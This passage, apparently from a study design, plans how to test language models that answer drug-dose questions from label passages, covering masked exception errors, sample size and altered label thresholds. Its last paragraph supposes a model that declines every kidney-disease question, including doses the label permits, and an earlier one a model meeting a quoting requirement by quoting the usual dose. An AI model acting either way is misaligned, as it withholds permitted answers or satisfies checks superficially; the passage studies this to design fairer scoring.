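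An overall score could again hide a failure to reduce errors on exceptions. Suppose the quotation requirement cut errors on ordinary patients from 10% to 4% but left errors on exceptions at 40%. If 95% of the patients were ordinary, the overall error rate would fall by about half, from 11.5% to 5.8%. This outcome is plausible because a model can satisfy the requirement by quoting the usual dose, even for an exception.

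The investigators would need about 150 exceptions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 40% to 25%, if they treated the answers as independent.

Further questions could test whether a model uses the passage or relies on what it has already learned. The investigators could change the limit in the enoxaparin table from 30 to 20 mL/min, so that under the altered label a patient at 22 mL/min should get the usual dose. A model that still recommended the dose for severe kidney disease would be relying on memory, or on a rule it had learned elsewhere. *MemoReason* (2026) warns that some earlier tests compared invented texts with a different set of real ones, or rewrote whole passages, so other differences could explain the results. Changing only the number would avoid this problem.

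A model that declined every question about kidney disease would make no errors on those exceptions, but it would also decline to give a dose for the patient at 60 mL/min, even though that dose is on the label. The investigators should therefore report how often a model gets both patients in a pair right, because a model that always gives the same dose or always declines can't do so.
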